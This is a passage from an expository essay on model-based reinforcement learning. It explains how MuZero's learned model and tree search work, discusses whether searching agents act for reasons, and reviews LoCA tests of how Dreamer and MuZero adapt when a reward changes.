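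Dreamer's estimates are less tied to one task than those of the recurrent agents. DreamerV3's latent state has to contain enough information to rebuild the whole image, so a vacuum trained to collect dust would probably also encode the cat in the doorway. An engineer who wanted the vacuum to find the cat could keep the world model and train a new reward predictor, actor and critic. The vacuum couldn't use the information to find the cat without this training, because Dreamer can use what it has learned for a new goal only after someone trains a new policy.

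Dreamer comes close to having the assessment of reliability described in the last question, one that changes the estimate. The divergence between the dynamics predictor's output and the encoder's measures surprise, and a run of large surprises would be a good sign that a sensor had failed. Dreamer uses this measure to adjust its weights during training but does not use it when acting. The encoder uses the memory when interpreting an image, so it may learn to give less weight to images that are often misleading, much as the tiger agent gives limited weight to a growl. But this weighting is fixed after training, so it would not help a vacuum whose camera began to fail later. The latent state also has no label showing whether it came from a real image or from imagination. A later section discusses this gap, which matters for perceptual reality monitoring.

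## MuZero: a model that predicts only what matters for choosing

A trained Dreamer agent chooses actions with a policy it learned from futures simulated by its world model. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, searches through possible futures before each move. Its model also predicts far less than Dreamer's, because MuZero doesn't have to reconstruct its observations.

MuZero developed out of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. AlphaZero had the rules of each game, and its search used them to work out the position after a move, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of a game (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). MuZero gets a list of the legal moves in the actual position and has to learn everything else.

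### Three functions in place of the rules

Suppose MuZero drives the robot vacuum. Its network has three parts:

- s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ). The representation function h turns recent observations into a latent state. In Go it receives the last 8 board positions, and in Atari video games the last 32 frames with the actions that went with them.
- rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ). The dynamics function g takes a latent state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state.
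- pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ). The prediction function f takes a latent state and returns a policy, which gives each action a probability, and a value.

k is the number of imagined steps, so s⁰ represents the present and s³ represents the situation after three imagined actions. Only h receives observations, so after the first latent state the model runs on its own output.

To train the network, the program takes a stretch of a stored game, encodes the first position with h, and applies g to the next five actions that the agent really took. It then compares the predictions with what happened:

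lₜ = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rₜᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vₜᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pₜᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

Here u is the reward the agent received. In board games z is the final result, and in Atari games it is the sum of the next few rewards plus an estimate of later rewards. The policy target π is how often the search tried each action at that point in the game. The last term keeps the weights θ small.

The policy target lets MuZero improve. The search usually finds better moves than the policy's first guess, so training shifts that guess towards the search's choice, and the next search starts from a better guess.

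The loss has no term for the observations, so the latent state has to support only predictions of reward, value and policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that this state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it", so it need not correspond to the true state of the world.

### The search before each move

Before it acts, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures with the current latent state at its root. It expands the tree by running simulations, 800 per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. Each simulation has three stages.

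1. Selection. Starting at the root, the program follows the action with the highest score until it reaches one it has not tried.
2. Expansion. It applies g to that action to get a reward and a new latent state, and applies f to the new state to get a policy and a value.
3. Backup. It passes the result back up the path and updates the average value of every action on it. If the path had predicted rewards of 0 and 4 and ended in a state worth 2, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the first action receives 0 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 2 = 5.22.

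The score in the selection stage is

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average value of the action so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P is the probability the policy assigned to the action, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N(s) is the total number of tries across all actions in that state. The factor c grows with the number of simulations but stays between 1.25 and 1.30 for up to 800 of them.

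Suppose the policy gives the kitchen a probability of 0.7 and the bedroom 0.3. After ten simulations, the search has tried the kitchen eight times with an average value of 0.6 and the bedroom twice with an average of 0.5. The kitchen scores 0.91 and the bedroom 0.90, so the next simulation goes to the kitchen. If the averages stay the same, the kitchen's score then falls to 0.89 and the bedroom's rises to 0.91, so the following simulation goes to the bedroom. The search therefore concentrates on actions that look good or that the policy recommends, but it also returns to actions it has tried less often. After the search, MuZero chooses an action at random, with higher probability for those it tried more often.

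MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier agent, which was model-free.

### Two rooms that the model may not tell apart

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, provide a theory of models like this. Planning methods evaluate a policy π by repeatedly applying an update to a function v that gives each state a value:

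(T_π v)(s) = average of [ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

The average is over the actions A that the policy might choose and the states S′ that might follow. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and a given set of functions v if they always produce the same update.

Suppose the vacuum is in a hall with a red room on the left and a blue room on the right. Each holds 4 grams of dust, so being in either is worth 4. Moving earns nothing, and γ is 0.9. Consider three models of this flat:

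| Model | Value of going left | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|
| True: red on the left, blue on the right | 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Swapped: blue on the left, red on the right | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Merged: both doors lead to the same room | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The three models are value equivalent as long as the two rooms have the same value. Training on reward, value and policy does not favor the true model, and MuZero may map the camera images of both rooms to one latent state.

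Now the owner decides that dust from the red room earns nothing. Under the true model, going left is worth 0 and going right is worth 3.6. The swapped model reverses these values, and the merged model gives both doors the same value. If MuZero has learned the merged model and visits the rooms equally often, its best single prediction of the reward in either room is 2. An engineer couldn't correct the reward prediction by hand, because no latent state represents only the red room. Further training would first have to change h so that the latent state encodes colour.

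MuZero may merge the rooms, but it doesn't have to, because training does not penalise it for keeping the colour. A large network may keep the colour by accident, as Mikulik and colleagues' networks kept the order of coin tosses, while a small network is more likely to lose it. Grimm and colleagues argue that leaving out such details is an advantage when a model has limited capacity. In their experiments on simple tasks, such as moving through four rooms or catching a falling object, agents that planned with value-equivalent models got more reward than agents whose models had learned to predict the next state, and the gap was widest when the models were smallest. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) adds that ordinary methods of model learning may model aspects of the world that are irrelevant to the task.

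The theory also shows when a value-equivalent model must be true. Each policy or function added to the sets rules out some false models. For example, if the red room is worth 0 under one of the functions, the swapped and merged models are no longer value-equivalent. In a world with finitely many states and actions, only the true model remains once there are as many independent value functions as states and enough policies to cover every action. Grimm and colleagues suggest that MuZero's predictions correspond to many policies and functions, which might explain why it outperforms similar agents.

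MuZero's task therefore determines how much of the world it has to represent. In Go, moving one stone can change who wins, so predicting the winner requires an accurate record of nearly the whole board. A robot vacuum rewarded only for collecting dust needs to represent where the dust is and how to reach it.

### What the learned model gets wrong

Minimising MuZero's loss should in theory bring its model close to value equivalence. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it does. The researchers trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks (balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards those actions produced in the real environment.

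The predictions were almost exact one or two steps ahead, but errors grew with the number of steps, even for actions the agent usually took. Errors were also larger for action sequences the agent was less likely to take. In the two control tasks, models from early in training made inaccurate predictions about the better policies their agents learned later. This limits what planning can achieve, since a search can't find a better way of acting if the model predicts too low a value for it.

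He et al. also ran the search without the policy's guidance, so that it treated all actions as equally promising. They replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the result would depend on the model alone. This search worked to some extent on the cart task, though much worse than with a perfect model, and failed completely on the other two tasks. With the policy's guidance, planning did better than the policy alone in the control tasks but not in Breakout. He et al. conclude that the policy both speeds up the search and keeps it among actions that the model has learned to evaluate.

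*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) examines what the latent states contain. The researchers trained agents on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games, and added a decoder that turns latent states back into images. In the board games, the decoded stones were accurate for the present position and stayed clear for the first few imagined steps, but were blurry after 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects were often blurred or missing, and the decoder could not recover the ball in Breakout even at the present step.

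Training the added decoder also pushes the latent states to preserve the image, a pressure absent from ordinary MuZero. Because the decoder had little effect on playing strength, the decoded boards show that MuZero can play well with a faithful record of the board, but not that it keeps one without the decoder. The missing ball is also weak evidence that the latent states lack it. A ball covers few pixels, so a decoder can leave it out with little increase in error, and an agent that keeps returning the ball must have some information about where it is.

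Guei and colleagues also decoded the positions that MuZero considered during a search in Gomoku, and some were impossible. In one, the search had placed a stone on an occupied point. In another, the search continued after Black had won and gave White five in a row as well. The predicted value still favoured Black, and values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of a game. MuZero's loss does not penalize errors in the position if the predicted outcome is right.

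Value errors also tend to cancel out. In Go, the model overvalued some imagined states and undervalued others, so averaging the values of 15 states was much more accurate than relying on a single late estimate. More simulations made the agents stronger at Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman performance fell beyond a few thousand simulations.

### How much the search contributes

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured how much MuZero's performance depends on its search. They switched off parts of the search on eight tasks, including Go, Sokoban, Ms. Pacman and three tasks with simulated robots. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and the full agent scores 100.

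| Where MuZero uses tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looks one step ahead to compute training targets) | 46.7 |
| Only to compute training targets | 68.5 |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| For both during training, but not in the final test | 90.3 |
| During training and in the final test | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search comes during training, when it gives the policy better moves to learn from. In the final test, search made a large difference only in Go and in one robot task, swinging up a two-jointed arm. Schrittwieser and colleagues found a similar contrast between Go and Atari games. In Go, MuZero kept getting stronger as its search time increased from the 0.1 seconds per move used in training to 10 seconds, and it did as well as an agent that searched with the true rules. In Atari games, it played well even without searching, and using more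 than about 100 simulations did not help.

Hamrick and colleagues also tried a search that works through actions in order, whether or not the policy recommends them. Performance collapsed, even when they replaced the learned model with a perfect simulator, because the value function was unreliable for actions the agent rarely took.

Search did little to help agents in unfamiliar mazes. When agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a small Pac-Man game played new ones, searching with the learned model helped slightly up to 125 simulations, but more simulations made performance worse. Searching with a perfect simulator helped more, but the agents still scored well below what direct training on the new mazes would have achieved. So even a correct model is of limited use if the policy and value estimates that guide the search don't carry over.

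### Chance, hidden information and later versions

MuZero's dynamics function returns a single next state for each action, which is a problem when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose the vacuum can drive round the corner to look at the kitchen door. If the door is open, as it is 70% of the time, the vacuum collects 10 grams. If it is shut, the vacuum returns to the bedroom and has time to collect only 3. Going to look is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.9 grams. But a search with only one latent state for "round the corner" must use the same next action whether the door is open or shut. It would calculate 0.7 × 10 = 7 grams for continuing to the kitchen and 3 for turning back, so it would value the trip at 7 grams.

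Stochastic MuZero, a 2021 successor, learns to predict several possible outcomes and the probability of each, and its search branches on these outcomes as well as on the agent's choices. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, this allows it to play games that involve chance, such as backgammon and the number puzzle 2048. It can represent a 70% chance that the door is open, which is closer to the tiger agent's belief state than anything in the original MuZero.

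Schrittwieser and colleagues say that MuZero does not directly address games with hidden information, like poker, where the value of a position depends on what each player thinks the others hold. ReBeL, a program Facebook researchers published in 2020, extends AlphaZero's approach to poker by searching over probability distributions for the players' hidden cards. It plans over beliefs in a more sophisticated way than the agent in the tiger problem, but like that agent, it is given the rules from the start.

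Other versions make MuZero more practical. *MiniZero* (2023), which compares AlphaZero and MuZero, describes Sampled MuZero, which handles continuous actions such as steering angles, and Gumbel MuZero and EfficientZero, which learn more efficiently. According to He and colleagues, Gumbel MuZero can play Go strongly with as few as two or four simulations per move. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups all of these into one family, whose models predict the quantities that matter for planning instead of reconstructing observations.

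EfficientZero matters most for the question of belief. In the original MuZero, the latent state that the model imagines for the red room need not match the one it computes when the vacuum arrives there, and researchers have found that the two often diverge. EfficientZero adds a loss term that penalises the difference. Its imagined states therefore have to agree with later observations, which gives them a standard of accuracy other than reward. The new term doesn't make the model represent the colour of the rooms, because a model that maps both rooms to the same latent state can still predict that state perfectly.

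### Does an agent that searches act for reasons?

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) argues that reinforcement-learning agents are agents in a minimal sense, and that some are capable of more. Butlin starts from Dretske's account of learned inner states that guide behaviour. An image classifier trained to label pandas fits this account but pursues no goal. Butlin therefore adds that an agent must produce outputs because they help it do well over a whole episode. Model-free agents also meet this condition.

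Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, then claims that systems which search forward in a model of their environment are capable of something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons". To get from search to reasons, the claim needs premises like these:

1. To act for a reason is to do something because one represents a consideration that counts in favour of doing it.
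2. What an action would lead to, given the agent's goals, is such a consideration.
3. An agent that searches forward represents what its possible actions would lead to, compares the results in the light of its goal, and acts on the comparison.

The argument is appealing because it explains what the model-free vacuum lacks. The vacuum stores a value of 7 for the kitchen but doesn't represent the considerations behind that value, as an agent that reaches 7 by searching does.

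MuZero casts doubt on the third premise, since its imagined states need not resemble the states its actions would lead to. One could reply that ranking the actions correctly is enough. A traveller who picks a hotel because it has a better rating acts for a reason, even if she knows nothing else about it. MuZero's reward predictions can also be true or false, and training corrects them when they are false.

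But this reply also applies to the model-free vacuum, whose values of 7 and 4 rank the actions and predict their rewards. If that were enough, an agent could act for reasons without searching, and Butlin's distinction would disappear. So the search must contribute something more than the final ranking.

MuZero's model adds the steps between an action and its reward. MuZero rates "go left" highly because it predicts that going left makes "clean" available and that cleaning then earns 4. The intermediate imagined state represents, at a minimum, a situation in which cleaning earns a reward. That is a coarse fact about the flat, and it remains true even if the model cannot tell red from blue. A colour-blind cleaner who goes into a room because it is dusty still has a good reason. So the states MuZero searches over must represent some facts, but not all of them, and the merged model meets this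 requirement for the task it was trained on.

The swapped model is a harder case. Suppose MuZero has separate latent states for the two rooms but expects the wrong one on the left. It seems better to say that MuZero has no belief about where the red room is than that it has a false one, because the error affects nothing the agent does and training would never correct it. The only content of these states would then be what MuZero uses to predict reward, value and policy. The case for a false belief is stronger with EfficientZero, because its training would correct the mismatch.

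The premise also requires the agent to act on the comparison. MuZero clearly does so in Go, since removing the search makes it much weaker. In most of Hamrick and colleagues' tasks, the policy alone would have done nearly as well, which suggests that the search often confirms a choice the agent would have made out of habit. People's reasoning often does the same, and someone who checks a familiar route on a map before setting out still has a reason for taking it. But the evidence that MuZero acts because of its search is weaker for these tasks.

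*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to form counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions as the essential property of agency. That definition includes MuZero but excludes the model-free agents that Butlin accepts as minimal agents. In an online discussion titled *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, one participant objects that powerful agents without search, such as AlphaZero with its search switched off, also seem to pursue goals. He thinks there is a smooth range between habitual and goal-directed behaviour. Hamrick and colleagues' results support him on outward performance, but they don't show whether two agents that play equally well choose their moves in the same way, which matters once conditions change.

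Dung's doubt about whether a system's reasons are its own applies fully to MuZero. MuZero can use search to estimate which action will score more points, but it has no way to evaluate whether points are worth having. This seems a better objection to holding MuZero morally responsible than to attributing beliefs to it. Many animals presumably can't question their goals either, and we still explain their behavior by their beliefs.

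Butlin's argument therefore works best for MuZero in Go, where the search matters and the task forces the model to track nearly everything on the board. In general, MuZero uses its predictions before every move, but they may cover little beyond what affects its reward. Dreamer models much more of its surroundings but does not use its predictions when it acts.

### The four questions put to MuZero

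At every move, MuZero uses recent observations to recompute a state that represents part of the world. Like Dreamer 4, it has no access to anything before the earliest frame in its input. This hardly matters in Go, chess and shogi because the whole board is visible, so its beliefs in those games are mostly model beliefs, about what follows from a move.

The search lets MuZero combine its information with a goal when it chooses an action. Suppose an engineer sets the predicted reward for kitchen dust to 0 by hand, while the policy still gives the kitchen 90% and the bedroom 10%. If the search finds that the bedroom is better, the selection rule assigns about nine of 50 simulations to the kitchen and the rest to the bedroom, so MuZero will probably go to the bedroom at once. A trained Dreamer would keep going to the kitchen. But MuZero's goal is also built into its policy and its value function,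 which estimates the reward beyond the end of the search, and both change only with training. When MuZero has to learn of a change in reward from its own experience, as in the test described in the next section, it performs much worse than an ideal planner.

MuZero does worst on whether its latent state can serve other goals. Training rewards it only for information that bears on one task, and researchers train a new network for each game. A vacuum trained this way might still represent the cat in the kitchen, but only if cats affected its dust collection or the information survived by chance. Because MuZero's latent states are designed for a single task, the inferential standard counts heavily against treating them as beliefs.

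MuZero does not assess whether its estimates are reliable. Its policy keeps the search near familiar actions, where the model tends to be accurate, and He and colleagues observe that this indirectly takes the model's uncertainty into account. This avoids most mistakes, but MuZero cannot tell where its model is wrong. When the search in Gomoku reached impossible positions, the decoded boards became blurry, but only the researchers could see this warning sign. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, a 2025 extension, estimates how uncertain the model's predictions are and uses that uncertainty in the search. Its estimates still concern predictions about the future, whereas HOT-3 is about the reliability of what the agent perceives now.

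## Changing the reward in one place: do these agents act on what they have just learned?

An engineer can edit MuZero's reward prediction for kitchen dust by hand and see what the search does next. Without such an edit, an agent has to learn about a changed reward from experience. If kitchen dust loses its value, the vacuum will learn this in the kitchen, and the test is whether it then chooses differently in the hallway. Psychologists have tested rats on this kind of problem since the early 1980s, and in 2020 reinforcement-learning researchers adapted their method for artificial agents.

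### Pressing a lever for spoiled food

In an experiment psychologists call outcome devaluation, rats first learn to press a lever for food pellets. The researchers then make the food unattractive to half of the rats, either by letting them eat their fill of it or by teaching them an aversion to it. The other half go through the same procedure with a different food. As *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes, the researchers then test the rats with the lever again, but pressing it now produces nothing.

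The experimenters must withhold the food during the test, because a rat that got a pellet and found it disgusting could learn from that to press less, just as the model-free vacuum lowers its stored value after each empty trip. Without pellets, the rats with the spoiled food can press less than the others only by combining two things they learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is no longer good. Heyes and Dickinson require the same combination for goal-directed action.

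Moderately trained rats do press less. After much longer training, they press as often as the other rats, a finding that *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits to Adams. Psychologists call the overtrained behaviour a habit, which *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes as something an animal does without having the goal in memory. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* found that mice with limited training also pressed less after 45 minutes of free access to the flavour of drink they had worked for than after free access to another flavour.

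Long training doesn't always produce a habit. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, animals with at least 100 training sessions still pressed less for alcohol if they had just had some. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that researchers may mistake a goal-directed action for a habit if the devaluation doesn't work properly, since an animal that still likes the food has reason to keep pressing.

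### Two goals and a one-way passage

The machine version comes from van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation. The agent's world has two goals at opposite ends, T1 and T2, and no reward anywhere else. The experiment has three phases:

1. T1 pays 4 points and T2 pays 2. The agent starts from places all over the world and trains until it has stopped improving.
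2. T1 now pays 1 point and T2 still pays 2. The agent starts only in a small zone around T1, which it cannot leave, so it can learn about the new reward but never sees T2.
3. The rewards stay as in phase 2, but the agent can start anywhere again.

The agent gets no signal when a phase changes. It is as if the owner cut the reward for kitchen dust, shut the vacuum in the kitchen for a week, and then put it back in the hallway.

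The change is small, but it should alter the agent's choice almost everywhere. In the first test world, a grid 25 squares long and 4 wide, the discount factor is 0.97. A reward of 4 is then worth more than a reward of 2 unless it is at least 23 steps further away, so in phase 1 the agent should head for T1 from nearly every square. In phase 2 the reward is 1 at T1 and 2 at T2, so by the same calculation the agent should head for T2 from nearly every square outside the zone. An agent that has a model of the whole grid can work this out without leaving the zone.

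Van Seijen and colleagues tested each agent at regular intervals during phase 3, starting it midway between the goals. They measured the fraction f of test runs in which it reached T2 in time, and added up the shortfall:

regret = Σᵢ (1 − fᵢ) × Δ

Here Δ is the number of training steps between tests. An agent that failed every test for 2,000 steps and then passed every test would have a regret of about 2,000. An ideal planner would have none, because it would go to T2 from the start of phase 3.

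On the grid, a simple agent that stored its model in a table and planned over every square had a regret of 0, while Sarsa(λ), a model-free method, had a regret of 14,920. A second version of the planner learned at a tenth of the normal speed. When it learned the second task from scratch, its regret was 78,790, far worse than Sarsa(λ)'s 30,090. After phases 1 and 2, however, its regret was still 0. The setup gives the agent as much time as it needs to learn about the change, so slow learning alone doesn't make an agent fail.

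### MuZero on the hill

The researchers tested MuZero on Mountain Car, in which a cart with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley to climb out. T1 was the top of the hill, and the cart reached T2 by nearly stopping at the bottom. Near the top, every action pushed the cart towards T1, so it couldn't escape.

| Agent | Regret when learning the new task from scratch | Regret after phases 1 and 2 |
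|---|---|---|
| Sarsa(λ) | 12,550 | 7,300 |
| MuZero, best settings | 15,210 | 2,240 |
| MuZero, worst settings | 14,450 | 6,120 |

MuZero learned more slowly than Sarsa(λ) from scratch but did clearly better after the two training phases, so it carried over something useful from them. But it fell well short of an ideal planner, even though the task is simple compared with the games it had mastered.

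The best settings added a moderate amount of random noise to the policy's recommendations at the start of each search, which made the search try actions it would otherwise neglect. With half as much noise, regret rose from 2,240 to 5,930. With three times as much, MuZero didn't learn the right behaviour. Running 100 simulations per move instead of 50 made little difference. Van Seijen and colleagues also tried PlaNet, a predecessor of Dreamer that searches for actions in its world model before each move, but it couldn't solve the task in the first place.

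### Good models that still fail

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the setup. The original score depended on where the test runs began and how long the agent had to reach T2, and in a world with chance events even a perfect agent could end up at the wrong goal. They also argued that phase 3 measures the wrong thing, since almost any learning agent improves once it can see the whole world again. In their version, an agent is adaptive if it earns close to the maximum reward in phase 1 and again by the end of phase 2, in tests that start from anywhere, with its learning frozen.

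They first compared three simple agents on the grid, each of which learned a model and stored it in a table. The three did about equally well in phase 1, but only one adapted in phase 2. The other two had different faults.

One of them had an accurate model but updated its stored values only for the square it was on. In phase 2 it therefore lowered the values only inside the zone, and the values outside still led it toward T1. When the agent reached the edge of the zone, the low values made it turn back, and then the old high values led it toward T1 again. This would explain why, in the tests, the failing agents mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. Sarsa(λ) did better by going to T1 as before and collecting its 1 point.

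The other failing agent had a model that predicted two steps ahead from the current square and the next action. The predicted second step depended on the agent's habits as well as on the grid, and by the end of phase 1 the agent usually headed for T1. The model would therefore predict that an agent stepping towards T2 would be back where it started after two steps. Van Seijen and colleagues had found the same weakness in 2020, when a one-step model had a regret of 1,680, a two-step model 24,870 and a five-step model 34,770.

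Wan and colleagues think the first fault partly explains MuZero's result, because MuZero computes its value targets only for positions it has visited. On Mountain Car, the goals are 80 to 120 steps away. A search of 50 simulations can't reach that far, so MuZero has to rely on values it learned while T1 still gave a reward of 4.

### What Dreamer's reward maps showed

Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a simulated two-jointed arm. The agent saw an image of the arm from above and earned points for each moment it kept the tip on one of two targets, in opposite corners. They made a one-way passage around one target and changed that target's reward from 4 to 1.

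Both agents store past experience in a large memory, the replay buffer, and train their models on random samples from it. In phase 2, the first target still gives a reward of 4 in most of those samples. The researchers therefore ran each agent both with its buffer intact and with the buffer emptied at the start of each phase and refilled with 50 episodes of random movement. Neither agent adapted in either case.

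To find out why, they mapped the reward that DreamerV2's model predicted for every position of the arm's tip. With the old buffer, the model still predicted far too much reward at the first target, even at the end of phase 3. With the emptied buffer, it correctly predicted 1 point there, but its predictions for the rest of the space were completely wrong. It had trained only on data from inside the zone, which overwrote what it had learned about everywhere else, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

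These are the third and fourth faults, interference from old data and forgetting, and avoiding one tends to cause the other. With a large buffer, the agent keeps training on outdated rewards, while with a small or empty one it forgets facts that are still true. Wan and colleagues built an agent that adapted on Mountain Car, but it used a simpler, linear model in which learning about one situation affects predictions about few others. When they gave the same agent neural networks, it again failed to adapt, and with longer training in phase 2 it forgot the reward at T2 altogether.

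### Forgetting in one place

A year later, members of the same team found a way round the dilemma. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) changed which samples the agent deletes. An ordinary replay buffer deletes its oldest sample when it is full, whereas theirs deletes the oldest sample in the new sample's neighbourhood.

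To do this, the agent needs a measure of which situations are close together. At the start of training it moves at random, and a network f learns to turn each situation s into a vector by minimising

L = Σ ‖f(s) − f(s′)‖² + (β − Σ ‖f(s) − f(s̄)‖²)²

where s′ is one action away from s, the situations s̄ are not, and β is a positive constant. The first term pulls neighbours together and the second pushes other situations apart. After that, f stays fixed. When a new sample arrives, the program finds all stored samples within a set distance of it. If there are already too many, it removes the oldest of them.

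The vacuum would thus gradually replace its old memories of kitchen dust with new ones and keep its memories of the bedroom. DreamerV2 and PlaNet train on sequences rather than single moments, so for them the researchers kept the recorded sequences but blanked out the rewards at the moments marked for removal from the buffer. The agents could then keep learning from old experience how the arm moves without relearning the target's old reward.

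With this buffer, both agents adapted and nearly reached the maximum reward in phase 2. DreamerV2 predicted about 1 point at the first target, compared with about 2.5 when it used a large ordinary buffer. With a small ordinary buffer it also predicted 1, but it had forgotten the second target. A simpler model-based agent on Mountain Car did well with about 30,000 stored samples but did not adapt with an ordinary buffer of 4.5 million.

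Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested the method only on changes in reward, in worlds that an agent can explore by moving at random. The arm needs only about 25 actions to reach a target. If the layout of the world also changed, the method's fixed measure of closeness could become wrong.

Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made an agent adapt faster by splitting its reward predictor. The agent groups situations by reward, which in these tests always gave three groups: the first goal, the second goal and everything else. When a classifier detects a reward that doesn't fit, the agent discards its old samples for that group and retrains only that group's part of the predictor, with the rest of the model frozen. This also worked when rewards varied at random around their averages and when the zone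 became slippery in phase 2. But the division suits the test well because usually only one group's reward changes. Finding the right groups would be harder in a house where dust, stairs and cats all matter.

### DreamerV3 and later agents

No LoCA result seems to exist for DreamerV3, Dreamer 4 or the successors of MuZero. Alver and colleagues cite DreamerV3, but they took their Dreamer baselines from the 2023 work, which used DreamerV2. But researchers have tested DreamerV3 on other kinds of change.

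*Mars* (2024) tested a DreamerV3 agent trained in Crafter, a survival game like a simple Minecraft, in versions of the game that broke its usual rules. The agent's average reward was 11.5 in the familiar game, 5.3 when only the terrain differed, and 1.2 when the terrain, survival rules and order of tasks all differed. The drop is strong evidence that the agent's behaviour was fitted to one world. The experiment doesn't test whether the agent could learn one new fact and use it elsewhere.

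More recent work mostly changes the environment's dynamics rather than its reward. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) altered the physics of a simulated walking robot controlled by DreamerV3. Training on only the last 10,000 steps of experience helped after a permanent change but hurt when the old physics came back. When the physics never changed, it lowered the score from 936 to 735. Discarding old experience therefore helps only if the agent can detect that a change is permanent. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) describes a DreamerV3 agent that monitors its prediction error for signs of a shift and discards old experience when it finds one. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), an agent controlling a small robot car needed about 10,000 steps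 to adjust to a single change in the car's handling, and about 40,000 to adapt from simulation to the real car. That paper left changes of reward for future work.

*Adaptive World Models* (2024) changed the goal by varying a simulated runner's target speed, and looked for where ordinary Dreamer begins to fail. Unlike in LoCA, the agent wasn't confined to one part of its world while it learned of the change, so adapting didn't require it to apply what it had learned in one place to another.

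*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) bears most directly on whether Dreamer's model guides what it does. In this study, DreamerV3 learned one task after another, and its performance on earlier tasks collapsed even though it kept all its past experience. The world model could still tell rewarding situations from unrewarding ones in the old tasks, and the value estimates had also survived. Only the actor had lost the skill. Ordinary practice in imagination, with the model frozen, failed to restore it in all three runs. Training the actor to copy the imagined trajectories that the model had scored highly restored it in all three, without any new experience. These results rest on only three runs per condition.

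DreamerV3's world model may also be less useful for new purposes than the agent's scores would lead one to expect. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) froze the world models of several agents after training and trained a new policy from scratch inside each. DreamerV3's own policy lost at Pong by an average of 5.5 points, while the new one lost by 20.9, where 21 is the worst possible. The new policy did worse in 23 of 26 Atari games. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may provide extra practice close to what the agent already does, rather than act as a simulator that could support any policy. They used a single training run per agent, and when they tested this explanation, it accounted for only part of the gap.

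### Familiar games with something changed

In a related group of tests, researchers change a familiar game and observe how a trained agent plays it without further training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered Atari games by editing the console's memory while the games ran. Most of the changes should make the game easier. For example, in one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the cars stand still.

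Over 120 people practised one game each for 10 to 15 minutes and then played the original and an altered version. They improved on 13 of the 15 altered games. The trained agents got worse on most of them, and even the best, IMPALA, lost more than half its performance on 10 of them. In Pong, the agents got worse because they had learned to judge where the ball is from the position of the computer opponent, which moves up and down with the ball. This stopped working when the researchers kept the opponent still while the ball came towards the agent.

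The comparison with people is a little unfair, because a person can learn during 15 minutes of play and the agents could not. People also already know what roads and balls are. But the Pong result doesn't depend on this comparison, because the agent could see the ball and had still learned a rule that was true only of one opponent.

All these agents were model-free or used hand-built lists of objects. *JAXtari* (2026), a newer set of Atari games that researchers can modify, also uses a model-free agent, PPO, as its baseline. There seems to be no comparable test of MuZero or Dreamer on altered Atari games. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (Tamassia and Böhmer, 2025) comes nearest, testing AlphaZero agents in environments that differed from their training environments. Standard AlphaZero assumes that the environment stays the same after training,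 and simple changes improved its performance considerably, even when it had little time to search.

### Did the beliefs fail to change, or fail to reach the action?

An agent that keeps going to T1 may know that the reward there is now 1 and go anyway, in which case what it has learned about the world doesn't guide what it does. Or it may not have learned the new reward properly, and then going to T1 may fit its beliefs.

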